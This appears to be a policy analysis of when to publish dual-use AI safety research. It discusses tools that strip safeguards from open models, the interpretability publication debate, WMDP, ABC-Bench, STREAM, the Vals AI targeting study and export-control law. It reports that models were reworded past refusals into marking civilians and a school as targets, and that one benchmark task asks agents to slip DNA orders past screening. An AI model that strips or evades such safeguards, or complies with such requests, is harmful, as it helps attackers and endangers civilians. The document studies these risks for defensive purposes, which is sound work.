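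Later figures suggest that they gave too little weight to ease of use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models that people had stripped of safeguards and posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Until late 2025, removing safeguards took some knowledge of how the networks work, and about 89 new stripped models appeared each month. Then someone released a tool that did it with a single command, and over the next four and a half months an average of about 338 appeared each month. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned of this pattern, in which a paper with no practical tools prompts further work that makes its findings easier to apply.

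The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models. People made the rest, roughly 150 a month, by other means, and that is still well above the earlier rate. The figures do not isolate the effect of the 2024 paper, and it is unclear how much harm followed. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use such models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the tool existed, when the models became easier to install on an ordinary computer. Convenience seems to have mattered both then and after the tool appeared.

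### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how the factors interact. The numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose 1,000 people want to strip an open model of its safeguards, and 200 of them already can. A paper on refusal enables another 40, but an easy tool based on the paper would enable 400 instead. Suppose also that the paper leads developers to build a partial fix into their next model, which stops half of the people who would otherwise succeed. The fix does not affect people who keep using the old model. The table gives the number of people who can strip the safeguards from the model they use.

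| | Nobody moves to the new model | 40% move | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Paper only | 240 | 192 | 120 |
| Paper and easy tool | 600 | 480 | 300 |

Before the easy tool exists, publishing the paper reduces misuse if more than a third of these people move to the new model. They might well move, since newer models are usually more capable. Once the tool exists, publication increases misuse even if everybody moves.

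The result depends on the assumption that developers need the paper to find the fix. If they would have found it anyway, publication only adds misusers. The table also counts people without weighting them by the harm they could do, even though one person who wants help with a nerve agent matters more than hundreds who want obscene stories.

### The debate over publishing interpretability

In 2023, safety researchers argued on internet forums about whether to publish interpretability work. They mostly worried about making AI more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the research but wanted some of it closed. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) argued that if researchers come to understand AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will probably have found ways to make it much more powerful first.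 From that point, he thought, they should share their findings only within a network of people who promise not to use them to advance AI. He did not think the field was close to that point. He accepted that secrecy would slow the research, and considered the open publication of work aimed directly at capabilities a much more pressing problem.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan preferred to decide case by case. They wanted researchers to weigh how much a result would help safety against how much it would help capabilities, and to show riskier results to a few trusted people first. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes one piece of their evidence. Two papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers who wrote them confirmed this. Induction heads are parts of a language model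 that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. The link is real, although the engineers might have had the same ideas without Anthropic's work.

Mckernon and Shovelain add their own example, DeepMind's finding about how the size of a language model should grow with computing power. The finding led to a better model, but it is a weak example because it came from comparing the performance of many models, without looking inside them. Their advice about which topics are safer is more useful. They think working out what an AI values is less risky than working out how it plans, because engineers could use that knowledge to make it plan better. They also think explanations meant for people are safer than explanations an AI could use to improve itself.

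Hobbhahn also argued that many forms of interpretability have a "defender's advantage", meaning they help people who want to make AI safe more than they help anyone else. In biosecurity, for comparison, better ventilation protects people from a virus without helping anybody make one. Interpretability plausibly works in a similar way, since a developer can use it to check a model for deception, while someone who only wants a stronger model can add data and computing power instead. But Hobbhahn conceded that a very detailed account of one phenomenon might have almost no defender's advantage.

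A blunter reply was that interpretability had added very little to capabilities, since most progress had come from larger models and trial and error. The counterargument is that interpretability did not yet work well, and a method too weak to improve a model is probably too weak to make it safe. Secrecy would also slow improvements to the methods. One commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability tools to open-source machine-learning software, which improved because thousands of people used it, complained about it and changed it. The commenter would have accepted AI advancing six months sooner if it meant everyone could look inside their models.

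Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 still suggests that interpretability research has done little to improve AI capabilities. Researchers are interested in using it for that purpose, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field's practical uses, cites work on optimising models that handle both text and images. But the gains look hard to generalise. The *Attention Sinks* study found that attention sinks arise through different mechanisms in different kinds of network, so a remedy for one may not work in another. AI companies may have made more use of findings that they have not published.

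Researchers also do not yet have the deep understanding that worried Soares. Barez and colleagues report that one leading method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a fairly small model, and they consider it impractical for the largest ones. Soares's argument is about what to do if the field succeeds, so it remains untested.

The defender's advantage has been weaker for the refusal finding. Hobbyists and a defence company used the finding, while developers of open models still lacked a reliable fix. Hobbhahn had expected the advantage to be weakest for narrow, detailed results like this one. The case also shows a gap in the 2023 debate, which focused much more on capabilities than on safeguards or military customers.

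The case-by-case view is the best supported, because the attention-sink and refusal findings carry very different risks. Barez and colleagues take a similar position. They want authors to weigh the harm of publishing detailed accounts of safety mechanisms, withhold them when warranted, and help developers fix a deployed model before describing how it fails. They oppose restricting interpretability research as such, because openness lets other people check results and find hidden failures.

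It is less clear that researchers examine each case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, acknowledges that people could use interpretability tools "to remove safety mechanisms". Papers on particular methods tend to express less concern. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a way to separate concepts that share a neuron, says its technique could help attackers or be used to manipulate a model's outputs, but that nothing beyond standard responsible practice is needed. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose method.

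*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives a worse reason in its checklist, where it states that safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse do not apply because the paper is about interpretability. That may be right for this paper, but the refusal paper could have given the same reason.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon's request to OpenAI is a harder case, because the customer and a safety team would want the same knowledge. Biddle reported in September 2026 that a contract document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine them for unspecified "national security problem sets". The Pentagon now denies, as OpenAI does, that any active contract contains the wording about refusals. An update covering classified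 networks, which OpenAI signed on February 27, also has a section headed "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out its text.

Nobody outside the negotiations knows which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the Pentagon may only have wanted fewer refusals of lawful requests. In EdgeRunner's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered only 4.2% of the veterans' questions. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figure exaggerates the everyday problem, but a military customer could still reasonably complain about it. The document's wording is not limited to questions like the veterans', however. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model with minimal refusals might agree.

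Suppose OpenAI's researchers explained what makes one of the company's models refuse requests. A safety team could use the explanation to make refusals harder to bypass, and to stop the model from turning away a nurse who asks about overdoses. A team working for the Pentagon could use it to make the model refuse less often. Any accurate explanation would be useful to both teams.

But publishing the explanation would probably make little difference to what OpenAI could supply. The company controls how it trains its models and employs people who could make the discovery themselves. It may not need interpretability at all. FitzGerald and colleagues found that raising their edited model's answer rate to 93% reduced its performance on other military tasks by 14%, and concluded that the lasting solution was to train a military model without the safety data from the start. OpenAI can do that, unlike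 many smaller companies.

Publication would do more for those smaller companies, and for hobbyists, if the explanation also applied to open models. They have the weights and enough skill to apply a finding but might not have made it themselves, so they gain the most from publication. OpenAI's researchers could therefore publish the explanation and withhold any software that applies it. This would only delay its use. The one-command tool appeared about a year and a half after the 2024 refusal paper, and a determined programmer could write another. The delay would be worthwhile if the developers of open models used it to make refusal harder to remove.

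## When evaluation results are dual-use

Evaluation results are dual-use when they can be used for both benefit and harm. Researchers who explain how refusal works can publish the explanation and withhold the software that applies it. Evaluators have more such choices, because a test report has several parts that carry different risks.

### The parts of an evaluation

In a variation on the earlier example, a tester asks a model to exploit the flaws in a hundred programs, but the model refuses. The tester then finds wording that gets around the refusal and adds some software tools, and the model breaks into sixty of the programs. Five parts of a full report on this test could help an attacker, and all five would also be useful to honest readers.

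| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | Why an honest reader wants it |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions (the hundred programs) | A list of flaws, some of them perhaps still unrepaired | To judge whether the test is hard and realistic |
| The model's answers (the sixty attacks) | Attacks that are ready to run | To confirm that the attacks work |
| The elicitation method (the wording and tools that drew out the capability) | A way to get the same help from the model | To repeat the test and see how hard the tester tried |
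| The score (60 out of 100) | A reason to choose this model over another | To decide how much caution the model needs |
| The statement that a safeguard fails | A reason to keep trying after a refusal | To press the developer for a repair |

Which part of an evaluation is dangerous to publish depends on the type of test. In a multiple-choice test the answers are only letters, so nearly all the risk is in the questions. When a test asks a model to write a working program or a laboratory procedure, the answer may be dangerous even if the question is harmless. Evaluators can usually withhold such answers, since most readers only need to know how the evaluators marked them. It is harder to decide whether to publish the elicitation methods, meaning how the tester got the model to perform. Other researchers need them to repeat the test, but wording that gets past a refusal in a test will probably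 work elsewhere.

Some evaluations, including some by armed forces, have no hazardous parts. The US Army War College (2026) gave four commercial models the oral examination that its students take, and no examiner failed any of them. The college then published the prompt, the marking scheme and the analysis software so that other military schools could repeat the exercise. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse these materials.

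### Attention hazard

An evaluation score, or a bare statement that a safeguard fails, can do harm even though it contains no instructions, because people can learn from it where to look. Biosecurity researchers call this an attention hazard. For example, a report that one chatbot answers questions about a toxin when its rivals refuse would help a poisoner choose a chatbot.

Editing a paper does little to reduce an attention hazard, because the finding itself attracts attention. Withholding a detail can even increase the hazard. If evaluators publish two tasks and withhold a third, readers learn which one the evaluators consider dangerous.

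A report of a weakness also reaches the people who could repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether attackers would discover the weakness independently applies here. If attackers already test every new model, they learn little from a published score, while a developer who had overlooked the problem may learn a lot.

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, proposes sorting the details of biological evaluations into three tiers, one for the public, one for networks of trusted experts and one for details that stay private. By default, a detail stays with the narrower audience and moves to a wider one only when there is high confidence about the effects. This default is sensible for the details of a test, but it is less clear that companies should apply it to the result, since they have commercial reasons to keep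 an embarrassing score private.

### The WMDP benchmark

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI led an attempt to publish a test for dangerous knowledge without revealing that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

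AI companies already ran tests of this kind privately. Li and colleagues objected that these tests covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in other ways. Outsiders also had no common test for comparing ways to make models safer. Li and colleagues particularly wanted to encourage research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge.

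The questions are a "proxy" because each one covers something close to dangerous knowledge but not especially dangerous itself. It might be a precursor that a weapon-maker would have to learn first, a less sensitive neighbour from the same topic, or a component, such as one of the several parts of a cyberweapon. A model that does badly on such questions probably lacks the knowledge to help a weapon-maker, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan.

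Subject experts then flagged any question they thought sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed those at once. Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export rules. The cybersecurity questions, more than half of the total, did not get the additional expert check. The experts also judged risk by their own standards, so two of them could have disagreed about the same question.

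Li and colleagues kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and used them to test whether the proxies worked. They gave both the private and the public questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, which got about the same share right on each set. They then applied their unlearning method, which cut the model's score on the public biology questions from 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on the private questions fell by a similar amount. This suggests that evaluators can withhold the most dangerous questions and still learn most of what they want to know. They tested only one small model, though, and a larger one might know the public facts and the sensitive ones to different degrees.

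The proxies in WMDP did not remove the attention hazard, because the benchmark comes with a list of categories that shows what specialists worry about. Li and colleagues omitted some areas of biology because they thought an open benchmark should not even name them. They also conceded that WMDP might "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and offered the screening as their response to that risk.

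Scale AI was a defence contractor, and its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, was one of the project's two senior advisers. The byline lists 23 institutions, including Scale AI and RTX BBN Technologies, a research subsidiary of the arms manufacturer RTX. The tie is material because defence contractors supplied staff for the work. Li and colleagues do not mention defence contracts, and the only funding they acknowledge is support for individual authors from two civilian AI safety programmes.

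WMDP is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already got 82% of the biology questions right. Li and colleagues drew many of those questions from freely available papers that models had probably seen in training, so a good score could partly reflect memorised facts. A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model would help someone with practical work in a laboratory.

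### ABC-Bench and the STREAM standard

Newer benchmarks ask models to carry out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents three tasks that could be steps towards making a dangerous organism. Two of them are routine in medical research. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, and in the other it writes code for a laboratory robot that joins them. The third task is to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders, and it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for doing that.

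The team, mostly from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested eight models and paid biologists to attempt the same tasks. Each model did better than the median expert on every task it attempted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the biologists, who had to write code for work they would normally do with design software. An older OpenAI model also wrote scripts for a robot in a real laboratory. After a person passed error messages back to the model, the robot assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts.

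Liu and colleagues published the benchmark's design and each model's scores but omitted the prompt for the screening task. They had written the prompt to disguise the task's purpose, so it was both a test question and an elicitation method. The disguise did not work on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which refused every time, but several other models attempted the task. Publishing the prompt would have given readers wording that had already worked on those models.

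ABC-Bench acknowledges the attention hazard and gives two further reasons for thinking it acceptable. The study measured what models can do without trying to provide new help to attackers, and the tasks test abilities "already documented in public literature". The second reason holds for the two routine tasks, but the paper reports elsewhere that the screening task has no published protocol, and uses this to explain why it was the hardest for models. The case for publishing therefore depends more on leaving out the prompt than the paper's statement suggests. The tables also show how well each model did on the screening task and how often it refused, which would help an attacker choose a model. On the other hand, AI companies already use ABC-Bench to test models before release, and policymakers could hardly act on a warning that did not name any models.

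Both funders that Liu and colleagues name, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are civilian. A review that began by checking for defence funding would have missed the most hazardous evaluation discussed so far.

Companies that run such tests before releasing a model usually describe them in a model report or system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what these reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report that meets the standard explains which threat the test is relevant to and gives an example question with a response. It states how many questions there were, how the evaluators marked the answers, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its best performance. It also gives the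 uncertainty in the score, a comparison with human performance if there is one, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Some of these details could be hazardous, particularly the example question and the elicitation method. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave anything too sensitive out of the public report and show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then contributes a statement to the report, so readers know that someone outside the company has seen the omitted details.

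STREAM covers only how well a test is reported, so a company could describe a poor test perfectly. That would still be an improvement, because experts could then point out the test's flaws.

### The Vals AI targeting study

Public tests of whether models will help with conventional weapons are newer. On November 17, 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which describes three exercises testing whether commercial models would identify targets for a weapons system. In one, models marked targets in pictures from attack and observation drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which Vals had built as a 3D scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. In another, models reported whether people were visible in drone images. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw the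 casualties.

The remaining exercise used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

Vals tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half identified targets as soon as Vals asked (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, Military Times, 2026), and nearly all did after Vals made a simple change to the task description. Most models also continued the survey after seeing casualties. In drone pictures, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight as targets.

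The table gives some of the results. The drone figures come from *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), and the Minab figures come from EconoTimes. According to Vals' charts, each Minab figure is based on 32 trials.

| Exercise | Model | Ordinary request | Changed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in drone pictures | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
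| | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked the school in Minab | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

These figures measure the models' willingness more than their skill. Vals did not set out to test accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in a real military system. It also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. General-purpose models were too slow and too large for live targeting from a drone.

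Vals worried most about non-state actors, such as armed groups. A group with a few drones and an ordinary subscription could ask a model to look through its footage. It could also have the model label large amounts of footage and use the labels to train a small, fast targeting system that runs on the drone. The second use seems more serious because it avoids the speed problem and the group would no longer need the commercial model afterwards.

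A large military has much less to gain from learning how to get round a refusal, since it can negotiate for a model that does not refuse. But it has good reason to care about the school result, because a commander who reads that a leading model marked a school in about two-thirds of trials should be less willing to rely on that model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models have been used to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that the focus should shift to whether such systems are fit for purpose under the conditions in which they are actually used. Academics had already published tests with a similar aim. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put models in charge of simulated conflicts and measured, among other things, how often they chose civilian targets.

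The Vals report therefore combines a finding that mostly protects people with one that could help an attacker. Vals could have published the error rates and the size of the change, and told only the developers what had caused it. Instead, it described the method in the report's summary, and news outlets soon repeated it. Withholding the method would probably not have delayed anyone for long, because it is so simple that many users would have thought of it themselves.

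In response to the publicity, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said that it was updating its models' training to cover drones. Those changes will not affect the Chinese open-weight models that Vals also tested.

Two months earlier Anthropic had published its own tests of whether models could locate people from fragments of information and write flight software for simulated attack drones. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of its launches, but that no model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive one. The paper gives the scores, the number of launches and the main reasons for failure, but not the models' flight code. It also outlines the engineering methods that the best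 model used, which are standard but more useful to a drone builder than a score.

Anthropic had by then introduced classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, to block weapons development. Yet Vals, an outside evaluator, reported that no classifier stopped any of its requests. Most likely, the classifiers screened for requests to design weapons and not for requests to identify what is in a picture. Anthropic's own published tests had not covered this gap.

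### Secret evaluations and open ones

The case against secrecy is that outsiders cannot check a secret evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues point out that model reports often leave out basic facts about method, and that companies sometimes alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. Testers work to commercial deadlines, which makes mistakes more likely. Companies in other industries have misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A defence contractor testing a model it hopes to sell to an army faces a similar temptation, and may be able to cite secrecy rules to justify withholding the details.

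The case against publishing a good test of a dangerous ability is that it can help others acquire that ability. Publication can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in training data and a model can then score well from memory. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep some questions private even when they are harmless.

These arguments conflict less than they appear, because most of what a checker needs is not hazardous. Someone who doubts a score will first want to know how many questions there were, who marked the answers, how much the results varied and how people did on the same test. A company can publish all of this without helping an attacker, except by drawing attention to the result. WMDP's private questions suggest that a company can often publish harmless substitutes for the dangerous questions too.

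The hardest decision is how much of the elicitation method to publish, and it should depend on the result. If a company reports that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, readers will suspect that the testers didn't try very hard, and only a detailed account of what they tried can address that. Publishing the account is fairly safe because the methods failed, although some might work on a stronger model. If the company reports that its model can help, publishing the method is dangerous, but readers need it less because companies do not usually exaggerate the dangers of their own products.

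Some companies gain from an alarming result. Anthropic used its drone results to argue for protecting democracies' advantage in computer chips, a policy it already favoured. A contractor that reports excellent performance at finding targets is advertising its product. In such cases, someone independent needs to see the method, even though it should not be made public. STREAM's third-party statement is the best arrangement available for this.

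A single third-party reviewer may miss what a larger group would notice, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that the field would benefit from sharing details with more reviewers. The reviewer may also have defence ties. The UK's AI Security Institute, an obvious candidate, works in partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. This matters little for a test of biological knowledge, but if the test were of a targeting model that the ministry wanted to buy, some readers would reasonably ask for a different reviewer.

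## Law and contract terms that limit publication

A company may need a government licence to show an outside reviewer the withheld parts of a dangerous evaluation. US export law can apply when an American company shows them to a British reviewer, even if they meet in San Francisco.

No general US law requires researchers to check an AI safety paper for potential misuse, and courts rarely let the government block publication. The legal limits come mostly from export controls, which restrict who may receive certain technical information, and from contracts in which researchers or their employers agree to ask permission before publishing. Defence work is more likely than civilian work to involve both.

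### Two sets of export rules

The US Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Both sets of rules cover information as well as goods. The controlled information is roughly what an engineer would need to know to develop, produce or use a listed item.

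*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives examples from biology. Unpublished information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin can fall under the EAR. Information on turning anthrax into a weapon can fall under the ITAR. The ITAR are stricter because almost any transfer of ITAR information to a foreign person needs the State Department's approval, while the EAR require a licence only for some kinds of information and some destinations.

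Most interpretability papers fall outside both sets of rules because they don't explain how to make or use anything on the lists. This is true of a paper about a neuron that tracks quotation marks, and probably also of the 2024 paper on refusal. But a contractor's report on why a missile's image classifier mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles would very likely count as ITAR information, because engineers would use it to improve a weapon. It is less clear when a model is itself a military item under the ITAR. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* raises this question, along with the status of source code and training data.

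Evaluations are more likely to fall under the rules, because a good test of a dangerous ability can make a model write dangerous information. Lawyers checked the WMDP benchmark's questions for this reason. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. With help from an ITAR specialist, the institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get round their safeguards. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably cover in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate. It also kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the results were.

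### Published work and fundamental research

The EAR and ITAR both exclude information that is already public. The EAR exclusion for "published" information covers anything available without limits on further distribution, including on public websites. The ITAR exclusion for "public domain" information is narrower and covers only information available through particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries.

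Authors can usually share drafts as well, because the EAR exclusion covers manuscripts they send to American or foreign co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of publishing them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

A related exclusion covers fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, sets out the rule in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not".

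The EAR definition of fundamental research does not depend on who does the research, so an AI company's work can qualify. The ITAR definition covers only research at accredited US universities, and Stony Brook University warns in its guidance that a university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything researchers used to get them. The University of California warns its staff that they may still need a licence if a project gives them access to controlled technology, for instance under a non-disclosure agreement. A company that decides to keep its results confidential loses the exclusion for those results.

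The EAR can make it legally riskier to handle a hazardous finding carefully than to publish it in full. The regulations generally stop applying if a company publishes every detail, but a company that publishes only the safe parts and shows the dangerous ones to a single trusted reviewer from abroad may be exporting controlled information.

### An evaluation with a British team member

Under the deemed-export rule, someone who releases controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, every citizenship the person has held counts, so a release to a Russian-born scientist who became British would be an export to both Russia and the United Kingdom. Neither set of rules treats a lawful permanent resident of the United States as foreign.

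Bloomfield and colleagues describe several exchanges that could break this rule. In one, an American evaluator shares test materials with a British employee of an AI company. Suppose the employee is a microbiologist on a work visa, and her company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The team first tests the model on ricin. An American member gets it to write a production method and asks a British colleague whether the method would work. Nobody has published the method, and the model may have combined public facts in a new way, so the company can't assume that the exclusion for published information applies. Showing the method to her may therefore count as an export to the United Kingdom. The UK belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and the US Export Administration Regulations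 (EAR) let Americans share much biological information with nationals of member countries without a licence. She can therefore probably see the method, but showing it to a Brazilian colleague would probably require a licence.

Suppose a company's evaluation team includes a biosecurity expert who is not American, and the team asks the model how to weaponise anthrax. The answer may fall under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover biological agents. If it does, the company needs the State Department's approval before it shows her the answer or discusses it with her. Bloomfield and colleagues write that approval can take a month or more, while companies try to finish evaluations within weeks. The company can delay the model's release, exclude her from the work or risk penalties. Excluding her may make the test worse,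 since many leading biosecurity experts are not American.

The same problem can return when the team writes its report and when engineers build a safeguard in response. A company can reduce the burden by applying in advance for an authorisation that lasts several years and names the people it covers. An EAR exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence might also allow a company to share EAR-controlled results with the UK's AI Security Institute.

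The EAR also forbid American evaluators, wherever they work, to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test does not violate this rule, but they want BIS to confirm it.

They give no example of the government punishing a company for a safety evaluation, and they do not measure how many evaluations the rules have delayed. Their best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's submission to the White House on October 27, 2025, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. OpenAI would benefit from lighter regulation, but its request was narrow.

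Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar with more conditions. They would keep the controls but let approved organisations work with specialists from low-risk countries if the organisations screened staff, kept records for the government and accepted audits. Developers also have a legal reason to test their models, because they may be responsible when their public models give controlled information to foreign users.

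As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued guidance on safety evaluations. In January, the State Department made final an ITAR exemption for the UK and Australia (DLA Piper, 2026), but it excludes biological agents, so the anthrax example would still need approval. In November, BIS set out new controls on AI chips and remote computing in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same rule withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the withdrawal removed the control-list entry for AI model weights. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the outputs of safety tests.

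### What a defence contract adds

A researcher with a defence contract may need permission to publish even when export controls don't apply. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract without written approval from the government's contracting officer. Under the 2016 text, contractors must request approval at least ten business days before release. They must put a similar requirement into their subcontracts, so the clause can bind a university that has never dealt with the Pentagon directly. The clause does not cover information that is already public, or projects that the contracting officer has confirmed in writing to be fundamental research.

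The Pentagon also marks technical documents with distribution statements, lettered A to F. Statement A, which appears on DARPA's guide to AI Forge, permits public release. Statement B limits a document to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under Statement F, readers must ask before sharing the document. An evaluation marked D could circulate widely among companies that sell AI to the armed forces without any independent safety researcher seeing it.

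Researchers can also lose the fundamental research exclusion by accepting an approval clause. Under the EAR, some kinds of review do not have this effect, as the table shows.

| Term or arrangement | Effect on the EAR exclusion |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may delay a paper briefly to protect a patent | The exclusion still applies |
| The sponsor checks only that the paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied | The exclusion still applies |
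| A federal agency or federally funded research centre reviews its own scientists' papers | The exclusion still applies |
| The contract mentions export law, or the government's right to classify information | The exclusion still applies |
| The authors volunteer for a US government review | The exclusion applies once they release the work in line with that review |
| The government may refuse permission to publish | The exclusion does not apply until the government has given permission and the authors are free to publish |
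| Only US citizens may work on a government-funded project | The exclusion does not apply until the researchers have met all such controls and are free to publish |

The loss of the exclusion is therefore often temporary, and it matters most while the research is under way. For example, a Chinese doctoral student in the United States might join a Pentagon-funded project on why a drone's navigation model fails. If the university is free to publish, she can see the results at once. If the Pentagon can block publication, the results come under the EAR until it clears them, and showing them to her may count as an export to China. Even without the exclusion, the need for a licence depends on what the results are about and who will see them.

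Universities have good reason to avoid such clauses, since they often employ foreign students and would have to track what each one may read. The University of California does not accept restrictions that would forfeit the exclusion, and it forbids employees to accept them in side agreements, even verbal ones. Berkeley Lab, a government-funded laboratory in California, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the research team's citizenship.

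An approval clause is a poor substitute for a dual-use review. A contracting officer has no particular duty to consider how fraudsters or terrorists might use a paper, and may have reasons to hold back a harmless one that embarrasses the sponsor. Someone who sets up a dual-use review should still consider the exclusion, because a board that could forbid publication on security grounds might count as a restriction the authors had accepted. A board that only gave advice probably would not.

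### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The exclusion in its present form grew out of a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open US science. In August 1982, pressure from the Defense Department led authors to withdraw more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego, days before it began. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem.

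The panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually known as the Corson report, later that year. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of Western technology, but that very little of the damage came from universities or open publication. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

1. It was developing quickly, with little time between the science and its application.
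2. It had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
3. Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
4. The United States was the only source, or other possible sources protected it equally well.

For research that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel suggested that authors send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

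These conditions would leave most AI safety research open. The finding about refusal meets the first condition and arguably the second, since a defence company applied it to a military model. It fails the fourth because researchers in many countries publish research on open models. However, the panel was thinking about one rival state with a large army, so its conditions do not address a criminal who copies a method from a paper, which is the main worry about publishing ways to weaken safeguards.

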